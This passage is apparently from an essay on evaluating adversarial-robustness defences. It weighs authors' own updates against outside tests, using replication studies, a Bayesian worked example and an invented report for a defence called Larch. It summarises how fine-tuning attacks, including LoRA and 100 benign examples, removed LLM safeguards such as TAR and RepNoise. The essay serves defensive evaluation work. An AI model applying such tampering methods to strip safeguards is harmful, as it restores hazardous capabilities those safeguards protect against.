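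The two image studies with broader selection rules found more scores that held up, or nearly did. Two of the nine scores in Athalye and colleagues' sample did so, and most gaps in Croce and Hein's were under 5 points. But Croce and Hein's gaps also look smaller because their attack wasn't adaptive and many of their models were variants of adversarial training, which has held up better than other methods. The available numbers don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

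Conferences also bias the sample. All three image studies drew on published papers, mostly from leading conferences, and a paper with an inflated score probably had a better chance of acceptance than one with an accurate, lower score. The results therefore describe the defences readers were most likely to hear about, and authors in general may be more accurate. The missing models in Croce and Hein's study could have the opposite effect and make authors look more accurate than they are, since those who can't supply a model or code may also have tested less carefully.

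Outsiders also make mistakes. A defence they rebuild may be worse than the original, and a model they retrain may differ from it. Even well-checked papers contain small inconsistencies. Croce and Hein write in their introduction that AutoAttack failed to lower two of the reported scores, but they give one in their abstract and results. That slip is harmless, but a reader who wants to rely on a single result from a large comparison should look for the code and either the altered images or the weights that were attacked.

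Outside evaluators sometimes have ties to the defences they test. Stephen Casper co-authored both Hossain and colleagues' study and LAT, one of the five defences the study tested using released weights. The study names only CRL and TAR as partial improvements, so in effect he helped publish an unfavourable update on his own method.

Authors' updated scores are hard to find in these comparisons, which mostly use the authors' original claims. A study published at the same time as its attacks can't include what authors do afterwards. Most of the authors whom Tramèr and colleagues contacted accepted the results in private correspondence, but that doesn't mean they published lower scores.

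For four models in Croce and Hein's table, two from Mądry's group and two from the TRADES authors, the "reported" score matches the strongest result that the group posted on its own public page, outside its papers. AutoAttack lowered these four scores by 1.1 to 3.4 points, less than the median gap of 3.9. However, both groups used forms of adversarial training, so the small gaps may be due more to the type of defence than to the extra testing.

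## How much should an author's own update count?

Who ran the test matters a lot to the credibility of some updates and hardly at all to that of others. This depends mainly on whether the authors claim that their defence is weaker than it looked, that it is still robust, or that somebody else's attack was invalid.

### What the update claims

Readers have to trust authors least when an update lowers the score. A valid attack sets an upper bound on robustness no matter who runs it. If authors publish the altered images that cut their defence's robust accuracy from 60% to 35%, anyone can run those images through the same checkpoint and check the figure. The authors also had good reason to look for bugs in the attack before publishing a result that made their defence look worse.

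Authors can still report a damaging result in a way that readers miss. TAR reported that LoRA training largely broke its safeguard, but the first version of the paper gave the average over 28 attacks as its main result. As Qi and colleagues point out, only two of the 28 used LoRA. Twenty used the same method, further training on a single dataset, with different settings. If 26 attacks leave a hazardous-knowledge score at 25% and two raise it to 65% (invented figures), the average is about 28% and the safeguard looks almost intact, even though an attacker would simply use LoRA. So in an author's update, the lowest robustness in the detailed results deserves more attention than the main result.

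A claim that the defence is still robust is much harder to check, because it rests on attacks that failed. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in how someone applied them. They ask authors to switch their frame of mind completely once the defence is finished, and to try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work. A reader can't observe a frame of mind, but some signs of effort are visible:

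- The authors tried the new attack on a similar model without the defence, and on other defences already known to be broken, and it succeeded there.
- Doubling the number of steps made no difference to the score.
- The authors explain why the defence might stop ordinary attacks from working, and describe an attack built to get around that.
- They ran the attack for about as long as a real attacker could. Carlini suggested 1,000 steps as a safe starting point in 2018, on the grounds that no realistic attacker can afford 100 steps but not 1,000.

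An update with none of these adds very little to the original paper, even if its authors are entirely honest.

Readers can often check authors' claims that an outside attack was invalid without deciding whom to trust. Fort had an obvious interest in finding a fault in the attack on his defence, but anyone could measure the oversized perturbations he reported. If the authors say that outsiders rebuilt the defence wrongly, however, someone has to run the attack on the original checkpoint, and the authors may be the only ones who have it. If they say that the attack fell outside the threat model, the test is whether it fell outside the one they published before the attack. Narrowing the threat model later may be sensible, but the attack still refutes the original claim.

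| The update claims | What settles it | Does it matter who ran the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness is lower than first reported | The altered images or tampered weights, scored on the original defence | Very little |
| The defence is still robust | Nothing settles it; the evidence is the effort put into breaking it | A lot, unless the authors document that effort well |
| An outside attack broke the rules | The attack's saved outputs and the original threat model | Very little |
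| Outsiders tested a faulty copy | The same attack on the original checkpoint | Only until the authors release the checkpoint |

### What each side knows and wants

Authors have practical advantages that are hard for outsiders to match. Carlini and colleagues mention that the 2018 study of nine conference defences took its team five times longer to rebuild the defences than to attack them. The original authors could have spent all of that time on the attack. They also have the checkpoints behind the published scores, which outsiders could not test for Adversarial Logit Pairing or for the largest version of Fort's defence. And they are likely to notice when somebody uses their method wrongly, because they know which settings matter and what normal behaviour looks like. When Qi and colleagues tested two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, they wrote to the original authors to confirm that their reimplementations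 were correct.

One reason not to rely on authors is that they want their defence to work, since a published defence brings citations and perhaps a job, which a retraction would not. Even disinterested authors would have trouble testing their own work, because they tend to test a defence with the same assumptions they used to design it.

RepNoise shows how this could happen. The paper described the defence as removing information about harmful content from the model, and its main attacks tried to put that information back by training on harmful questions and answers. Training on harmless text couldn't restore information that was really gone, so anyone who believed the description would have had little reason to try it. Qi and colleagues trained the protected model on just 100 examples with no harmful questions among them, and it largely recovered its ability to answer such questions. They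 got this result with two different sets of 100, one that taught the model a new persona and one made up of ordinary requests, so the information had probably been in the model all along.

Outside teams also have an interest in the result, because breaking a defence is publishable, while failing to break one after a month of attacks usually isn't. This gives them a reason to choose weak targets and to stop checking once the score is low enough. Programmers look for bugs when they get an unwelcome number, so authors are more likely to find the errors that lower their scores, and attackers the errors that raise them. The first attack on Fort's defence fits this pattern, since a score of 4% was just what an experienced attacker would have expected. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their corrected report that researchers have to test attacks as rigorously as defences.

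That report also includes a second outside evaluation, which is a good remedy for an outsider's bias. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had evaluated the same defence at about the same time, and the two groups combined their results. One attack, based on a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left robust accuracy at 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, within three points of the scores from the ordinary PGD attack. (Each group appears to have contributed one of the two attacks.) Both attacks replaced the defence's combining rule during the search, so they aren't fully independent, but a bug in one team's code is now an unlikely explanation for the low scores.

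The line between authors and outsiders isn't sharp either. Carlini's co-authors on *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* include Papernot, who invented defensive distillation, and Kurakin and Goodfellow, who proposed Adversarial Logit Pairing. Other researchers' attacks had undermined both defences by then, and that experience may make these co-authors better qualified to advise on testing defences.

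### Shared authorship in other fields

Nobody seems to have counted how often defence authors' updates hold up compared with outsiders' tests, but researchers in other fields have studied whether a repeated experiment is more likely to agree with the original when the same people run it.

In the best-known study, *Replications in Psychology Research* (2012), Makel, Plucker and Hegarty searched the complete publication history, back to 1900, of the 100 psychology journals with the highest impact factors. About 1.6% of articles used the term "replication". The researchers judged 68% of a random sample of 500 of these to be actual replications, which put the overall rate at 1.07%. Most replications agreed with the original study, but agreement was significantly less likely when the two articles had no author in common.

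The 1.07% figure is doubtful. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* reports four studies that re-examined it, and argues that even a thorough database search can miss many replications. The criticism concerns how common replications are, not shared authorship, although the missed replications could have had a different success rate.

Education research shows a similar pattern. Makel and Plucker found 221 replications among 164,589 articles, and the original researchers had done 48.2% of those replications, according to Inside Higher Ed. According to *Replication*, an essay on medical education research, almost two thirds of the 221 agreed with the original study, but only about half did when the two studies shared no authors. If roughly half of the replications shared an author with the original, these figures imply that about 80% of that half agreed with it.

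Such a gap can have innocent explanations. The original team knows how to run the experiment properly, and outsiders may prefer to repeat results they already doubt. Laws (2016), in *Psychology, replication & beyond*, adds that only 18% of the psychology replications were direct, meaning that they repeated the original procedure rather than testing the same idea another way, and that the original authors carried out most of these. The kind of replication could therefore explain some of the difference in agreement. Laws also quotes a warning from the psychologist Bakan, made almost fifty years earlier, that researchers who repeat their own work should question their attachment to the first result, and those who repeat someone else's should watch for a "possible motivation for showing the earlier investigator to be in error".

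Two further results suggest that the innocent explanations are incomplete. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, used a large project in which independent teams repeated 100 psychology experiments. Of the original results, 97 were statistically significant. If all of those effects had been real and as large as first reported, about 89 should have replicated, but only 35 did. Kunert found that effects the original authors had shown more than once in the same paper were no more likely to replicate. The second result concerns social priming, the idea that subtle cues can noticeably change how people behave. Times Higher Education reported on an analysis from the University of Gothenburg, then still under peer review, whose lead author said that the team "could not find a single convincing independent replication".

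Readers also see only some of authors' repeats of their own work. *Biomedical researchers’ perspectives on the reproducibility of research* surveyed researchers, 874 of whom had tried to replicate one of their own published studies. Of these, 373 (43%) had failed at least once, and only 313 (36%) had published their most recent attempt. Among the 880 who had tried to replicate another team's work, 724 (82%) had failed at least once. The 43% and 82% aren't directly comparable, because someone who makes more attempts is more likely to fail at least once. If defence authors behave the same way, many of their reruns are never published as updates.

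In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with looser rules for cases such as very large speed-ups. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference to his success rate.

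Raff found that getting a reply from a paper's authors made a very large difference to whether he could reproduce it. He emailed authors with questions about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors didn't.

| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Raff wrote and they replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| Raff wrote and they didn't reply | 24 | 1 (4%) |
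| No contact | 205 | 139 (68%) |

The last row follows from Raff's totals and suggests that he mostly wrote when he was stuck. The replies can't account for the whole gap between the first two rows. Authors who answer questions may also keep better records and write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that getting a reply may have made him more motivated. He also did all the reproductions himself and chose the papers according to his own interests. But these factors are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, and he often wrote to ask about details that the papers had left out.

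The evidence from psychology applies only partly to robustness scores. Psychologists who repeat an experiment recruit new participants, so even a perfect repeat of a true result can fail by chance. Authors who rerun an attack on a saved checkpoint with the same images will get almost the same score however bad the attack is, so a matching score proves less than a successful repeat in psychology.

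Success also means something different in all of these studies, where a replication succeeds if it matches the original claim. RepNoise met that standard, since its published scores were reproducible, but the safeguard still failed. Raff's result is a good argument for talking to authors, since they helped him get the same results they had, but it doesn't show that those results would have survived someone trying to break them.

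Finally, when a psychology replication fails, researchers argue about what differed between the two experiments, and often nobody can resolve it. With an adversarial example, both sides can inspect the example itself. The psychology findings are therefore most relevant to "still robust" updates, where there is nothing to inspect, and have very little to do with an author's report of a lower score.

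A middle course is for outsiders to re-test a defence while in contact with the original team, as Qi and colleagues were with the RepNoise and TAR teams. This gives them the team's knowledge, while the choice of attacks and the decision to publish stay with people who have no stake in the defence. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, a review of articles from 2018 and 2019, sorted 177 replication studies by their connection to the original team. Sixteen shared an author with the original, 44 reported contact but shared no author, and 117 had neither.

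### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much the source of a report should matter. In this example, where all the figures are invented, a defence is "robust" if its true robust accuracy is at least 40%, and "weak" otherwise. Before any new test, experience with similar defences suggests a 20% chance that this one is robust.

Either a defence's own authors or an outside team could test it. If the defence is robust, either team will report "still robust" with probability 0.9. (The other 0.1 allows for mistakes such as an attack that breaks the perturbation bound.) If the defence is weak, its authors will report "still robust" with probability 0.6, because they often miss the attack that works. Outsiders miss it less often and will report "still robust" with probability 0.2.

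With $r$ for the probability of the report if the defence is robust and $w$ for its probability if the defence is weak, the chance that the defence is robust, given the report, is

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.2\,r}{0.2\,r + 0.8\,w}$$

For the authors' report this is $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) \approx 27\%$, and for the outsiders' it is $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16) \approx 53\%$. A favourable report from the authors therefore barely changes a sceptical reader's estimate, while the same report from outsiders leads that reader to think the defence is slightly more likely to be robust than not.

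Now suppose the report is "not robust". The probabilities are then 0.1 and 0.4 for the authors, and 0.1 and 0.8 for the outsiders.

| Chance that the defence is robust | After "still robust" | After "not robust" |
|---|---|---|
| Report from the authors | 27% | 6% |
| Report from outsiders | 53% | 3% |

The source of an update makes a difference of 26 points when the result is "robust" and 3 points when it is "not robust". If readers can also check the attack's outputs, a false "not robust" becomes less likely, and both figures in the last column fall towards zero.

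The authors' report counts for less only because $w$ is 0.6. The example doesn't assume that they are dishonest. If they test hard enough to bring $w$ down to 0.2, their report counts as much as the outsiders'. An outsider who runs a standard attack at its default settings may also have a $w$ of 0.6 or higher, and their report shouldn't count for more just because they are an outsider.

Selective reporting can remove most of the small gain from 20% to 27%. Suppose the authors run three independent tests of the same quality and publish only the most favourable result. The chance of at least one "still robust" result is $1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999$ for a robust defence and $1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$ for a weak one, so publishing such a result raises the reader's estimate only from 20% to 21%.

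Two favourable reports, one from each team, would raise the chance to 63% if the teams' mistakes were independent. But if the outsiders reuse the authors' attack code, they will miss whatever the authors missed, and the chance stays close to 27%. The result also depends on the starting figure. Adversarial training has held up better than most methods, so a reader might start at 50% for a new variant of it. A favourable report would then raise the chance to 60% if it came from the authors, or 82% if it came from outsiders.

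### What to put in an update

Authors can't do much about having a stake in the result, but they can publish enough for readers to check their work. The guidance from Carlini and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues covers most of what an update needs:

- The checkpoint and code version. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release the exact model they evaluated, with a one-line script that runs the complete defence on any input.
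- The old and new scores side by side, on the same inputs and under the same threat model, with a reason for the difference. "We used a stronger attack" is too vague to help anyone. "The old attack took its gradients through a rounding step" is specific enough to check.
- The attack's saved outputs.
- A separate scorer, like the script that Zhang and colleagues adopted after their own bug.
- Every seed, with its own result, and the worst result for the defence in a prominent place.
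- The compute and time spent. Qi and colleagues mention a rating for safes, TL-15, which certifies that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it states the skill, the tools and the time. "Robust to our attacks" states none of them.
- Who ran the test, who wrote the attack and the scorer, and whether anybody outside the team has tried.

If the defence itself has changed, the update also needs fresh tests of ordinary performance, for the reasons that TAR's second checkpoint made clear.

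No list can replace thinking about the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could probably satisfy every item on their own, much longer checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences fail to satisfy all of them.

Here is how a short report might look for an invented defence called Larch, a filter placed in front of an image classifier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
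| Defence | Larch 1.0, with no randomness at test time |
| Files | Weights and code from the original release, identified by their digests |
| Threat model | White-box and untargeted, with a bound of 8/255, as in the original paper |
| Test inputs | The first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, as in the original paper |
| People | Two of Larch's three authors wrote and ran the attacks. A colleague outside the team wrote the scorer. No outside team has attacked Larch yet. |
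| Effort | Nine working days and about six hours on one GPU |
| Checks on the attack | The new PGD attack fools the classifier on every image when the filter is absent. Doubling its steps on seed 1 fooled one more image. |
| Checks on the outputs | The largest change to any pixel value is 8/255, and every image is legal. All the altered images are available for download. |
| Reason for the change | The original attack took gradients through the filter's rounding step, which gave it almost nothing to follow. |

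The scores are percentages of images classified correctly:

| Attack | Work per image, per seed | Seeds 1 to 5 | All seeds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86.1 |
| Original PGD, as published | 20 steps | 54.2 (one seed) | – |
| Original PGD, rerun | 20 steps | 54.0, 54.2, 54.1, 54.3, 54.2 | 53.1 |
| PGD with a smooth substitute for the filter | 1,000 steps | 39.4, 38.9, 39.1, 39.6, 39.0 | 37.5 |
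| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 47.2, 46.8, 47.5, 47.0, 46.9 | 45.0 |
| All of the above | – | – | **36.8** |

The rerun of the original attack agrees with the published 54.2%, so the old and new code test the same thing. The checkpoint and images are also unchanged, so the whole 17.4-point drop comes from better attacks and from combining them. A reader who distrusts Larch's authors can download the images, run the scorer and confirm that the defence gets no more than 36.8% of them right.

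The same reader should be more careful about assuming the defence will keep its 36.8%. The report gives some reasons for confidence, since the new attack works when the filter is absent and has almost stopped improving, and the gradient-free attack does worse than the gradient-based one. But the people who designed the filter also chose the substitute for it, and nobody else has tried a different one. An outside team could start from the released files and spend its nine days trying other substitutes.

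Authors who build safeguards for language models can't always be this open. A tampering attack produces a complete model with its safeguard removed, and publishing that model would give everyone what the safeguard was meant to keep from them. They can still publish the seeds, the training logs and the letter the tampered model chose for each multiple-choice question, and let an outside evaluator score the weights in private.
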